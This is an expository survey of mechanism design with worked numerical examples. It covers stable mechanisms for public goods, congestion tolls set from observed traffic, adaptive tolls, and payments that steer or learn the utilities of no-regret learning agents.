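*Designing stable mechanisms for economic environments* (Healy and Mathevet, 2012) shows that the positive slopes of a supermodular game do not by themselves make its equilibrium stable. In its example, two players choose numbers between −100 and 100, and each one's best reply is twice the other's number. The game is supermodular but has equilibria at −100, 0 and 100, so the theorem of Milgrom and Roberts guarantees only that play will end somewhere between −100 and 100. Players who start at 1 move to 2, 4, 8 and on to 100. Without limits on the numbers, zero is the only equilibrium, and play moves away from it forever.

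They prefer contractive mechanisms, in which any change in messages changes the best replies by at most a fixed fraction, below 1, of that change. Such a game has only one equilibrium. If all recent messages lie within some distance of it, the best replies to them lie within a fraction of that distance, and the next replies within a fraction of that. Every learning rule that replies to recent play therefore converges, including replies to an average of recent rounds.

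In the Groves-Ledyard game, contraction requires a much smaller γ than supermodularity. In the design that Chen and Tang used, the steepest marginal value falls by 16 per unit and the flattest by 2. The formula above then gives these slopes:

| γ | Slope for the steepest marginal value | Slope for the flattest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.76 | −2.57 |
| 10 | −2.33 | 0 |
| 30 | −1.00 | 0.62 |
| 80 | 0 | 0.85 |
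| 260 | 0.64 | 0.95 |

Contraction begins at γ = 30 and supermodularity at 80. In laboratory results that Healy and Mathevet summarize, play did not converge at γ = 1, converged very slowly at 10 and converged quickly from 30 upwards. This pattern favours contraction over supermodularity as the predictor of convergence, although the slow convergence at 10 fits neither theory. Convergence began to slow again at 260, as expected with slopes so close to 1.

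Healy and Mathevet also prove that no smooth mechanism in which each person sends a single number can both be contractive and have exactly the Lindahl allocations as its equilibria. With one number each, the mechanism has to let people choose the quantity as they would in a market, at a price that depends only on the others' messages. If a person's options formed a curve instead of a straight line, some possible utility would create an equilibrium that is not a Lindahl allocation.

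A simple case shows why this leads to instability. Suppose the quantity is the sum of all the messages, everyone's marginal value falls at the same rate, and person j raises their message by 1. The others each cut their message by 1 to restore the quantity, then adjust for any change in their own price. The prices always sum to the unit cost and j's price has not changed, so the others' price changes sum to zero, and so do their reactions to them. In a group of five, the other four therefore cut their messages by a total of 4 in response to j's increase of 1.

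In Healy and Mathevet's mechanism, each person reports a requested quantity and a guess about a neighbour's request. The quantity provided is the average request. People pay a penalty when their guess, or their neighbour's guess about them, is wrong. These penalties disappear at equilibrium, where the guesses are right, so they do not distort the allocation. Away from equilibrium, they discourage sudden changes in requests. The designer can also set the prices so that a person's response to a lower price nearly cancels their response to a higher total. With at least five people, an extra term balances the budget in every round, even before play settles.

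Utility must still be quasilinear, and the designer must know upper and lower limits on how fast marginal values fall. If marginal value is almost flat, a tiny price change makes a person want a very different quantity, and no mechanism can then be contractive. Earlier theorems by Jordan and by Taesung Kim rule out a well-behaved mechanism that is stable for all preferences.

Earnings also depend on what happens before play reaches equilibrium, which takes many rounds. Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker (2011), in *Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms*, compared the mechanisms of Walker, Kim and Yan Chen in the laboratory. Chen's mechanism is supermodular under suitable parameters, but Kim's did better, which Healy and Mathevet attribute to its smaller penalties and budget imbalances before play settles. Van Essen and Walker (2015), in *A Simple Market-Like Allocation Mechanism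 for Public Goods*, later made behaviour away from equilibrium a design requirement.

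## Tolls that follow observed behaviour

An externality is a cost or benefit that one agent's action imposes on others. Drivers who join a crowded road slow down everyone else on it, but they consider only their own delay when choosing a route. A designer can correct this by charging them for the delay they cause others. The designer adjusts the charges after observing what people do, instead of relying on messages from them as in the public-goods games.

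### Pigou's two roads

The English economist Arthur Pigou proposed such charges in 1920, and a standard example with two roads is named after him. The first road always takes 1 hour. The second takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. The second road is never slower, so without a toll everyone takes it and spends an hour. If half the drivers took each road, the average time would be 3/4 of an hour, but drivers on the first road would want to switch to the second, which takes only half an hour.

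A small group that joins the second road delays the share x already there by a total of x hours per new driver. Pigou's toll equals this delay at the best split, which is worth half an hour, so the designer must know the best split in advance to set it. The designer can instead charge the current x. The travel time and toll on the second road then add up to x + x = 2x, and drivers stop switching when 2x = 1.

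Suppose that everyone starts on the second road, and that each day its share of drivers changes by 0.2 times its cost advantage over the first road:

| Day | Share on the second road, and toll | Time plus toll on the second road | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.840 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 1.36 | 0.782 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.22 | 0.762 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 1.13 | 0.754 |

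The last column leaves out the tolls because the designer can return the money to the drivers in equal shares.

Without tolls, the average travel time is 4/3 of the best possible. Farokhi and Johansson (2015), in *A piecewise-constant congestion taxing policy for repeated routing games*, cite a proof that this ratio can never be higher when every delay rises linearly with traffic. The ratio can be much higher with steeper delays. If the second road took x¹⁰ hours, everyone would still take it and spend an hour travelling, while the best split would take 0.28 hours on average.

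Suppose the first road has pleasant scenery, which drivers value as much as 0.2 hours of travel time, and the designer doesn't know this. Drivers then treat the first road as a 0.8-hour trip, so the toll of x leads to 2x = 0.8 and a share of 0.4, which is the new best split. A fixed toll of half an hour would give a share of 0.3.

### Why total welfare rises

A potential game is one in which a single function, the potential, describes everybody's incentives. With a large population, let x_i be the share of people who choose action i and F_i(x) the payoff from choosing it. The game has a potential f if

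∂f/∂x_i = F_i(x) for every action i.

The potential f rises when people move to actions with higher payoffs, so −f can serve as a Lyapunov function. On Pigou's roads without a toll, the payoffs are −1 and −x₂, and the potential is −x₁ − x₂²/2, which is highest when everyone takes the second road. With the toll, the second payoff is −2x₂ and the potential is −x₁ − x₂², the negative of total travel time. Drivers who switch roads only to raise their own payoff therefore reduce total travel time.

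The economist William Sandholm showed that this works well beyond two roads. In 2002, Sandholm, in *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*, analysed road networks, and Sandholm (2004), in *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation*, extended the result to other externalities. Each person's payoff from action i is F_i(x) plus a private taste for that action. The toll on action i is its current externality:

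P_i(x) = −Σ_j x_j ∂F_j/∂x_i.

Leaving tastes aside, total welfare is Σ_j x_j F_j(x). Its derivative with respect to x_i is

F_i(x) + Σ_j x_j ∂F_j/∂x_i = F_i(x) − P_i(x),

which is what someone who chooses i gets after paying the toll. Private tastes add the same amount to the total as they do to each person's payoff. Total welfare is therefore the potential of the game with tolls, whatever the tastes are.

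Sandholm's result covers any adjustment process that meets three conditions: it is smooth, growth in the use of actions is positively correlated with their payoffs on average, and people stop changing only at a Nash equilibrium. Total welfare then rises until the process reaches an equilibrium. If total welfare, not counting people's tastes, is a concave function of the shares of people choosing each action, every equilibrium has the largest possible total welfare, so people end up at an efficient outcome from any starting point.

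The tolls can also create a potential function where none existed. When commuters choose their departure times as well as their routes, early and late drivers do not delay each other equally. A potential function requires their effects on each other's payoffs to be equal, so traffic is not guaranteed to settle without tolls. Tolls equal to the current externalities make these effects equal once the tolls are included in the payoffs.

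### What the designer must know

For a road, the externality is the number of cars multiplied by the extra delay that one more car causes. The designer must therefore know the traffic on each road and how steeply its delay rises, but not how much drivers value their trips or how they learn. Each road's toll depends only on its own traffic. Link prices in a data network also depend only on each link's own traffic, but they are dual prices that reflect scarce capacity.

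An error in the slope need not be serious. If the designer of the toll on Pigou's roads thinks the delay rises half as fast as it does, the toll is x/2, two thirds of the drivers take the second road, and the average time falls to 0.778 hours, which is 89 percent of the possible improvement.

A VCG mechanism would collect every driver's report, compute the best assignment, and then have to enforce it, because a driver assigned a long detour may take the short road instead. Tolls avoid this problem because they depend on which road a driver takes and not on who the driver is, but they cannot make any route a dominant strategy. If one driver preferred the second road whatever the others did, all drivers with the same tastes would too, and they would never split between the roads. Sandholm's result is weaker than dominance because drivers learn to make the efficient choices over time. It also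 assumes that each driver is too small to affect the toll.

Once traffic settles, the designer can observe the efficient tolls and fix them at those levels. On the scenic roads, the toll would be 0.4. Traffic would then return to the efficient split after a disturbance, but a fixed toll would be wrong if drivers' tastes changed.

Lahkar and Ramani (2021), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Pollution Control in Competitive Markets*, apply the same idea to firms that pollute. The regulator taxes each firm for the damage its current output causes, so it must observe that output and know the damage, but it does not need to know the firms' costs or the demand for their products.

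The information advantage is smaller for public goods, because the externality of a contribution is the sum of everyone's marginal benefits, which is the private information that agents must report in the MDP procedure. In *Evolutionary Implementation in Aggregative Games*, which covers public goods and shared resources with people who differ in their payoffs, Lahkar and Mukherjee (2020) argue that a planner can estimate current externalities with established empirical methods. Estimating them is easier for traffic, where sensors can measure delays.

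### When one efficient choice encourages another

Concavity holds on road networks where each road's delay is increasing and convex in its traffic. It often fails when people benefit from making the same choice. Suppose ten people each choose between two file formats, A and B. Each user of A gets 1 for every person using A, including themselves, and each user of B gets 0.8 for every person using B. The total payoff is 100 if all ten use A and 80 if all ten use B.

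The charge is now a subsidy, because each user benefits the others. If everyone starts with B, each person gets 8 plus a subsidy of 7.2, for a total of 15.2. Anyone who switched alone would get only 1, so everyone stays with B, although A is better.

Occasional mistakes can break such deadlocks. *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2005) models a group in which one randomly chosen person at a time reconsiders and picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(payoff/η), where η measures how error-prone people are. Under the externality charges, the long-run share of time that the group spends in any state is proportional to e^(total payoff/η). As η approaches zero, the group spends nearly all its time in the most efficient state, and this result requires no concavity condition.

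The long run may be extremely long, however. To leave format B, four people in a row have to switch against their own interest, after which A becomes the better choice:

| η | Time with everyone on A, relative to everyone on B | Chance that the next four choices are all switches to A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55 times as long | 1 in 5,000 |
| 2 | 22,000 times as long | 1 in 100 million |

Fewer mistakes make the efficient state more dominant in the long run, but they also make it harder to reach.

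### Drivers who value time differently

Sandholm's tolls assume that all drivers value their time equally, but one driver may value an hour three times as much as another. The externality of an extra car then depends on how much the drivers it delays value their time, which traffic counts do not measure.

Fujishima (2025), in *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum*, studies this problem with two identical roads, each of which takes y hours to drive when a share y of the drivers uses it. Half the drivers value an hour at 0.5 and half at 1.5. If a road carries half the drivers, its externality is 0.25 if those drivers all have the low value of time and 0.75 if they all have the high one.

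The efficient assignment puts all the low-value drivers and a sixth of the high-value drivers on one road, and the remaining high-value drivers on the other. The first road then carries 7/12 of the traffic, and the total cost of delay is 0.479, compared with 0.5 if both groups divide equally between the roads.

Suppose the designer can see exactly who is on each road and charges the true current externality. If both groups divide equally, the two roads have the same delay and the same toll, so nobody has a reason to move. This inefficient split is an equilibrium, but it is a saddle point, which traffic approaches from some directions and leaves in others. There are two efficient splits, since either road can be the crowded one, and most starting points lead to one of them. Traffic that passes near the saddle leaves slowly, because the push away from it is about 18 times weaker than the pull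 towards it.

Fujishima's alternative uses only the number of cars on each road. The designer picks one of the efficient splits as a target and always assumes that each road has the mix of drivers it would have there. In the example, this gives:

| | Road 1 (crowded) | Road 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-value share of its drivers at the target | 6/7 | 0 |
| Assumed value of an hour | 0.643 | 1.5 |
| Toll when each road has half the cars | 0.321 | 0.75 |
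| Toll at the target | 0.375 | 0.625 |

The tolls are correct only once traffic reaches the target. They also remove the bad equilibrium, because equal traffic now produces unequal tolls. Drivers move to road 1 until its delay makes some of the high-value drivers switch back. Fujishima proves that the target is globally stable if drivers adjust by imitating others who do better.

The result shows that more accurate tolls are not always better for stability, but it loses Sandholm's information advantage. The designer must know each group's value of time and size, and must compute the efficient split beforehand. Fujishima suggests estimating values of time from wage data. The proof covers only two groups and two roads.

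*Online Learning for Traffic Routing under Unknown Preferences* (2022) drops the assumption that the designer knows these values. It sets tolls using only past traffic totals on each road, aiming to steer drivers towards the efficient pattern over time.

### Roads whose delays are unknown

A designer who does not know how delay depends on traffic can try different tolls and observe how traffic responds. Bhaskar, Ligett and colleagues (2014), in *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions*, assume that the designer already has a target traffic pattern, such as one that keeps cars away from schools. In each trial, the designer posts tolls and sees the equilibrium traffic. If it differs from the target, the designer can rule out some combinations of delay functions and tolls. The number of trials needed grows only polynomially with the size of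 the problem.

This method finds the right tolls but may not identify the delay functions. For example, if there is only one road, everyone uses it at any toll, so observing the traffic gives no information about the delay. Even for parallel roads with straight-line delays, the number of trials must grow at least in proportion to the number of roads.

Finding the efficient pattern as well takes more trials. In the model of Cui, Fazel and Du (2024), in *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, the designer sees the traffic and delay on every road after drivers settle. Some trials use tolls chosen to push traffic to a point where a small further change reveals something about a road not yet understood. To get within ε of the lowest total travel time, the method needs on the order of

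βF²/ε

trials, where F is the number of roads and β limits how quickly the slope of a delay function can change. With 20 roads, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 4,000 trials, ignoring constants. If traffic takes a week to settle after each change, they would take 77 years. The method avoids the exponential number of trials that testing every possible toll schedule would take, but knowing the delay functions in advance is still worth a great deal.

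### Tolls that change slowly

Sandholm's tolls change at every instant. Drivers may prefer tolls that stay fixed for a while, but infrequent updates can prevent the tolls from converging. Suppose the designer waits for traffic on Pigou's roads to settle and then sets the second road's toll equal to the externality just observed. With no toll, everyone uses the second road, so the next toll is 1. Nobody then uses that road, so the toll returns to 0, and the cycle repeats forever.

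Averaging prevents this. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, use the rule

new toll = (1 − β) × old toll + β × current externality.

With β = 0.25 and traffic that settles between updates, the toll rises from 0 to 0.25, then 0.375, then 0.4375, halving its gap to the correct toll of 0.5 with each update.

In the general scheme, agents need not reach equilibrium before the designer updates the tolls. In each round, they move part of the way towards a new choice, using any learning rule that would converge to the equilibrium if the tolls were fixed. The agents' and designer's step sizes both shrink over time, but the designer's shrinks faster, so agents eventually face tolls that are almost constant. For example, if the step sizes in round k are k^(−0.6) for the agents and k^(−0.9) for the designer, the designer's is about an eighth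 of the agents' after 1,000 rounds.

If tolls and choices both stop changing, the choices are an equilibrium and each toll equals the externality there. Each agent's marginal cost plus the toll then equals the marginal cost to society, so the outcome is efficient. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that exactly one list of tolls has this property. Their proof assumes that the equilibrium for any tolls is unique and varies smoothly with them, and that the social cost is strictly convex.

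Reaching these tolls takes a further condition. If agents always moved to equilibrium at once, adjusting tolls towards the current externality would have to be stable. The proven cases differ in strength:

- In games where each agent's cost depends on a weighted sum of others' actions, convergence holds from any starting point if the agents' effects on one another are symmetric and not too strong. In the main example, the designer wants each agent to reach a known target.
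- In road networks, the proof covers only tolls that start near the correct ones, and every cheapest route must carry some traffic at the efficient outcome.
- Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design*, also cover Cournot competition, in which a few firms choose how much to produce.

Changing tolls in whatever direction reduces total travel time, an obvious alternative to the externality rule, can fail. Maheshwari and colleagues give an example with two identical roads, where each road's travel time in hours equals its share of drivers. If the second road's toll is 1.5 higher, everyone uses the first. A small change in either toll moves nobody, so the designer sees no improvement in any direction and stops at an average time of 1 hour instead of half an hour. The externality rule still works because it raises the toll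 on the full road and lowers the toll on the empty one.

Farokhi and Johansson study tolls that the designer announces for a week or a month, based on traffic in the preceding period. Under two common learning rules, traffic converges to the efficient pattern if drivers adjust their behaviour in steps that shrink roughly as 1/k in round k. With constant steps, the proof guarantees only that traffic ends up near that pattern. But drivers choose their own step sizes, and very small steps make them slow to respond when conditions change.

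A toll can also build up until traffic reaches a known goal. *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First-Order Payoff Modifications* (2025) simulates a network with a shortcut that attracts half the drivers. The toll on the shortcut grows while drivers use it, apart from a slow decay. Traffic converges under three different learning rules. The designer needs to know that the shortcut should be empty, but not exactly how drivers trade money for time.

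These models assume that people eventually find the better option. In *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026), travellers learn only from their own trips. Very impatient travellers may never try an uncertain road and so never learn whether it is faster. As travellers become more patient, fixed tolls bring total travel time to its minimum, while without tolls it can be up to a third higher. In one example, the toll cuts average travel time from 1/2 to 7/16. Setting the toll requires knowing the efficient traffic in advance.

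### Tolls on real roads

In 1975, Singapore introduced the first congestion charge, for driving into the city centre at peak hours. Police checked stickers on windscreens until electronic collection began in 1998. Electronic tolls can differ between roads and vary with current traffic, as Sandholm's scheme requires. William Vickrey, whose auctions led to VCG payments, had proposed charging drivers through electronic devices in their cars.

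The express lanes on Interstate 15 in San Diego come closer to a toll that follows behaviour. Farokhi and Johansson report that solo drivers pay a toll of up to eight dollars, which changes every six minutes in 25-cent steps depending on how crowded the lanes are. The public and the media generally considered the scheme fair and effective, possibly because drivers could still use the free lanes, but their approval does not show that the tolls matched the externality. The scheme cannot produce fully efficient traffic, because drivers in the free lanes pay nothing for the delay they cause.

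Stockholm made its congestion charge permanent in August 2007 after a seven-month trial, and a study of the trial found shorter travel times. A later study concluded that the charge would have to rise as the county's population grew to keep traffic at the same level. A toll based on current traffic would rise automatically, whereas Stockholm's rises only if somebody decides to raise it.

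## Payments to learning agents whose utilities are unknown

Tolls set at the current externality lead agents to an efficient outcome when each agent's gain is also a gain in total welfare. But a designer may want a particular outcome in a game without this property, and may be unable to charge anyone. Suppose the designer can only promise to pay agents for certain actions, on top of what they get from the game.

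### Promises that never fall due

In a stag hunt, two agents each choose between stag, which they can catch only together, and hare. The table gives agent one's utility first:

| | Two hunts stag | Two hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **One hunts stag** | 1, 1 | 0, 0.7 |
| **One hunts hare** | 0.7, 0 | 0.6, 0.6 |

There are two Nash equilibria: both agents hunt stag, or both hunt hare. To get the stag equilibrium, which is better, the designer can promise to pay 1 to any agent who hunts stag while the other hunts hare. Stag is then worth 1 whatever the other agent does, and hare is never worth more than 0.7. Both agents hunt stag, so the designer pays nothing.

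In *K-Implementation* (2011, first presented in 2003), Monderer and Tennenholtz study an outside party who cannot change a game's rules or forbid any action, but whose promises of payment the agents trust. Promises k-implement an outcome if they lead rational agents to choose it and the party ends up paying k. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, a promise like the one above implements any equilibrium without randomization at zero cost. An agent who plays their part gets at least 1 if others deviate, and if nobody deviates, their part is already their best choice because the outcome is an equilibrium. Any other outcome requires actual payment, because some agent would gain by deviating alone and must be paid not to.

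To make the promise, the designer needs to know only the range of the agents' utilities and that the chosen outcome is an equilibrium.

### Agents with no regret

Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that agents see which action is best and choose it. Agents who learn by playing repeatedly may take time to find it. An agent's regret after T rounds is what the best single action would have earned against everyone else's choices, minus what the agent did earn:

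R(T) = max over a of Σ_t [u_t(a) − u_t(a_t)],

where a_t is the agent's choice in round t and u_t(a) is what action a would have earned in that round, including payments. If an agent earned 60 over 100 rounds, and hunting hare every time would have earned 66, the regret is 6, or 0.06 per round. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret, R(T)/T, approaches zero.

A common method of this kind, multiplicative weights, adds up what each action would have earned so far and picks each action with probability proportional to e^(η × its total), where η is a step size. With m actions and a suitable η, its regret over T rounds is at most √(T log m). For two actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 83, or less than 0.01 per round.

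The no-regret assumption is weak. It does not determine what an agent does in any particular round, and without payments the two hunters could hunt hare forever and have no regret.

### Payments that shrink over time

In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026, first presented in 2024) add a small bonus α to the promised payment whenever an agent plays its part in the chosen equilibrium. Without the bonus, that part might be only as good for the agent as another action, and a no-regret learner could then play either.

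With the bonus, every departure costs the agent at least α, so an agent with regret R departs at most R/α times on average. A larger bonus reduces departures but costs more. If n agents each have regret R, setting α to √(nR/T) balances the two. The table shows the resulting limits for two agents whose regret is √T:

| Rounds | Bonus | Share of rounds with a departure | Average payment per agent | Total payment per agent |
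|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.141 | 14% | 0.28 | 2,800 |
| 1 million | 0.045 | 4.5% | 0.09 | 89,000 |
| 100 million | 0.014 | 1.4% | 0.03 | 2.8 million |

Departures and average payments both fall as T^(−1/4), while the total payment keeps growing.

A fixed total budget cannot work. Suppose both agents in the stag hunt choose hare whenever that is an equilibrium, taking the designer's promised payments into account. To break this equilibrium, the designer must promise more than 0.6 to an agent who hunts stag alone. The agents can respond by having that agent hunt stag alone and collect the payment. A budget of 60 lasts for at most 100 such rounds, after which both agents hunt hare forever. Their total regret stays below a fixed number, so their average regret still vanishes.

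### What the designer must see and signal

In a game with several moves, such as poker, the designer may see only the moves agents make, not what they would have done in other situations. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that no fixed cap on the size of a payment then works for every game. Their counterexample is a stag hunt with many players, where the payment must draw a player away from hunting hare but must not be owed once everyone hunts stag. Only a payment for a rare event does both, and with more players the event becomes rarer and the payment must be larger. Steering works again if the largest payment can grow as T^(1/8), but the average payment then falls only as T^(−1/8).

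Some targets require signals as well as payments. Suppose two agents each get 1 if their choices match and −1 if they differ, and the designer wants each of them to toss a coin. If the agents choose an equilibrium without randomization whenever one exists, they will match unless the designer pays each of them at least 2 to differ. If the designer instead promises payments that remove every such equilibrium, it still has to make large payments, so without signals the average payment cannot shrink to zero.

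Private recommendations solve this problem. The designer draws a combination of actions at random and tells each agent only their own action. If no agent gains by disobeying, the recommendations form a correlated equilibrium. Following the recommendation is then an ordinary action that the designer can reward with the bonus and the promise.

### Why trial payments mislead

A designer who does not know the utilities cannot tell which outcomes are equilibria. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, learn the utilities by paying agents and watching their choices. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the designer can pay each agent up to 2 per round for each action.

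Using binary search to find the payment at which an agent switches actions fails if the agent remembers earlier rounds. Suppose an agent has two actions, worth 0.8 and 0.2 per round, so the switching point is a payment of 0.6 for action two. If the designer pays nothing for 1,000 rounds, action one is 600 ahead in total earnings. The designer then offers 1 for action two, which makes it worth 1.2 per round. Its total catches up by 0.4 per round, so it takes 1,500 rounds to draw level. Until then, an agent who plays the action with the higher total keeps playing action one without any regret. The designer would wrongly conclude that the utilities differ by more than 1.

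### Paying less for whatever the agent plays

Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead adjust the payments after every round and use their average over all rounds. The payment for each action starts at 1. After each round, the designer lowers each action's payment in proportion to how much the agent played it, then raises all payments equally so that they average 1 again. With two actions and a step size of 0.4, the payment for the chosen action falls by 0.2 and the other rises by 0.2.

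In the example below, the agent always chooses the action that currently earns more, and so has no regret:

| Round | Payment for one | Payment for two | One earns | Two earns | Agent plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | one |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | one |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | two |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | one |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | two |

The payments keep alternating, but their averages approach 0.7 and 1.3. After 100 rounds, the average payment for action one is 0.704. At 0.7 and 1.3, both actions earn 1.5, so the payments differ by 0.6, the same amount as the utilities.

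The method treats the interaction as a zero-sum game in which the agent tries to maximize its earnings and the designer tries to minimize them. At equilibrium, each payment is a constant minus the action's utility. Any other payments with the same average would let some action earn more than 1.5. The designer cannot calculate the agent's earnings, but the rate at which they rise with each payment equals how often the agent plays that action. Excess demand on the shared link gave the designer a slope in the same way.

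Memory does not affect this argument, which uses only totals over all rounds. Suppose the average payment for action one were 0.7 + d. An agent who always played action one would then have earned 1.5 + d per round. The designer could have limited the agent's earnings to 1.5 per round by always paying 0.7 for action one and 1.3 for action two, so the agent earned at most 1.5 plus the designer's average regret. Always playing action one would have earned at most the agent's average regret more than that. Hence d is at most the sum of the two average regrets, which are both small. The same argument for action two rules out an average that is too low.

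With m actions and an agent whose regret is at most C√T, learning the utilities to within ε takes on the order of (m³ + C²m²)/ε² rounds.

### What payments cannot reveal

An agent with utilities of 0.6 and 0 would behave exactly like one with 0.8 and 0.2, because regret depends only on differences between actions. This matters more when agents affect each other. Suppose two neighbours can each be quiet or noisy:

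| | Two is quiet | Two is noisy |
|---|---|---|
| **One is quiet** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.7 |
| **One is noisy** | 0.7, 0 | 0.4, 0.4 |

A designer can use payments to learn that agent one gains 0.2 from being noisy when agent two is quiet, and 0.4 when agent two is noisy. The designer would learn the same gains if agent one enjoyed agent two's noise and had utilities of 0.5 and 0.9 in the right-hand column instead of 0 and 0.4. If both neighbours disliked noise, as in the table, the efficient outcome would be for both to be quiet, with a total utility of 1. If both enjoyed it, the efficient outcome would be for both to be noisy, with a total of 1.8. The agents would respond to payments in the same way in both cases, so the designer needs another way to measure the harm, such as the sensors used to measure delays on a road.

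### Several agents and private signals

To learn one agent's utilities, the designer must hold the other agents' actions fixed. The designer pays each of them 2 for playing a specified action, which makes that action better than any other by at least 1, so they rarely deviate. The designer then runs the method above on the remaining agent, and repeats this for every combination of the others' actions and for every agent.

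Memory becomes a problem again when the designer moves from one stage to the next. Suppose an agent gets no utility from the game itself. The designer pays 2 for action A for 500 rounds and then 2 for action B for 500 rounds, and the agent follows the payments. The agent earns 2,000, while either action alone would have earned 1,000, so its regret is −1,000. The agent could then ignore a payment of 2 for the next 500 rounds and still have no regret, and the designer would learn nothing from those rounds.

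Zhang, Chen and colleagues solve this by sending each agent a signal that either names an action or marks the agent as the one whose utilities the designer is learning. They assume that each agent has no regret over the rounds with each signal, counted separately, so gains under one signal cannot offset poor choices under another. An agent can meet this condition by running a separate learning algorithm for each signal, which ordinary no-regret learning does not require.

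### How many rounds it takes

Let M be the number of possible combinations of the agents' actions, so three agents with four actions each give M = 64. The method learns all the utilities to within ε in M^O(1)/ε² rounds, meaning a fixed power of M divided by ε².

In each round, the designer may see only one combination of actions, which carries at most log₂ M bits. Describing the utilities of n agents takes on the order of nM log(1/ε) bits, so any method needs at least about nM log(1/ε)/log M rounds. For the three agents and ε = 0.1, this is about a hundred rounds, ignoring constants. The amount that agents must reveal also sets a minimum for bundles of items.

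The other limit, C²/(4ε²), comes from the agents' regret. An agent with regret up to C√T can behave as if each utility were slightly different, and the designer cannot detect this until T is large enough. With C = 1, an accuracy of 0.1 takes at least 25 rounds, and 0.01 takes at least 2,500.

Learning the agents' utilities also costs money, roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Zhang, Chen and colleagues show this with a game in which one agent prefers an action that makes everyone else's choices irrelevant. To see how the others behave, the designer must give that agent a payment of 1 in every round.

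### A fresh start for every test

Binary search works if agents forget earlier rounds. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) give agents a new signal, called a context, for every test payment and assume that agents start learning afresh under each one.

In the example with utilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the designer at first knows only that action one's utility exceeds action two's by a gap between 0 and 1. With C = 1, the designer offers 0.25 for action two for 256 rounds, and 0.75 for another 256 rounds under a different context. The agent mostly plays action one at 0.25 and action two at 0.75. Allowing for the agent's regret, the designer concludes that the gap is between 0.17 and 0.83. The next tests, at 0.33 and 0.67, last 576 rounds each. The test at 0.67 may be unclear because it is close to the true gap of 0.6, but the designer always spaces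 the two payments so that at least one gives a clear result.

For several agents, this takes on the order of Mn³C²/ε² rounds. Leaving out constants, three agents with four actions each, C = 1 and ε = 0.1 would need about 173,000 rounds, compared with about 14 billion under the bound that Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove. This reduction depends on agents treating each context as a new problem, because an agent who recognized the same game from one test to the next would bring back the error caused by memory.

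Yorulmaz and Başar also extend the method to games with several moves where the designer sees only what happened in each round, a case Zhang, Farina and colleagues had left open. They combine learning with steering, so that the designer's shortfall from the best equilibrium shrinks as T^(−1/4) and average payments shrink as T^(−1/8). In simulations of the stag hunt above, agents soon followed the recommendations, but the recommendations took longer to improve.

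### The designer's objective and efficiency

After learning the game, the designer chooses an outcome. Zhang, Chen and colleagues assume that the designer has a known utility for every combination of actions and maximizes this utility minus the payments, averaged over all rounds. The best plan is a correlated equilibrium with payments, in which the designer recommends actions and promises money so that no agent gains by disobeying.

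For example, suppose two agents each choose X or Y. Agent one wants their choices to differ, and agent two wants them to match. Each gets 1 for succeeding and 0 for failing, and the designer must prevent them from both choosing X. The designer can recommend (X, Y), (Y, X) and (Y, Y) with equal probability, where the first letter is agent one's action. Only agent two, when told to play X, would gain by disobeying, since agent one is then playing Y. Promising agent two a payment of 1 for obeying that recommendation removes the gain and costs the designer an average of 1/3 per round.

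The promised payment must depend on the recommendation as well as the actions. If agent two could collect 1 by playing X whenever agent one played Y, agent two would also play X when told to play Y, because that would earn 1 on average, compared with ½ for obeying.

Against some no-regret learners, even a designer who knows all the utilities can beat the best such plan by at most order T^(−1/2). A designer who starts without knowing them can get within order T^(−1/4) of that plan by first learning the game and then recommending the best plan, with slightly larger payments to cover estimation errors. Ignoring constants that grow with the size of the game, the shortfall is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100 million.

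*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) studies a designer who must also estimate the agents' rewards in a mean-field game, where each agent in a large population responds to average behaviour. Over T rounds, the total shortfall and total payments grow as T^(5/6), so their per-round averages fall only as T^(−1/6).

A designer who maximizes its utility minus payments may choose an inefficient outcome, even if that utility is the total value to the agents. In the noise example, the total value is 1 if both neighbours stay quiet and 0.8 if the designer allows noise. To keep them quiet, the designer must pay each neighbour 0.2 per round, which leaves 0.6. The designer therefore allows the noise, although quiet is efficient and the payments are only transfers.

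The two goals coincide when the designer's utility is the total value and the efficient outcome is already an equilibrium, because the necessary payments then shrink to zero. The stag hunt meets both conditions. The two goals also coincide if the designer puts no weight on the money paid out. In every case, the designer must learn the total value from another source, since it can infer from payments only how an agent's utility differs between that agent's own actions.

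### Learning from recommendations or a known formula

A designer who cannot pay agents can still learn about their utilities from how they respond to recommendations. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) studies agents who know how the designer draws recommendations and sometimes switch to any action that is at least as good as the recommended one. In the stag hunt, an agent gains 0.3 from choosing stag over hare if the other agent hunts stag, and loses 0.6 if the other hunts hare. The designer can recommend hare while varying the chance q that the other agent will hunt stag. The agent starts switching to stag at q = 2/3, where 0.3q = 0.6(1 − q), so the designer learns that the loss is twice the gain.

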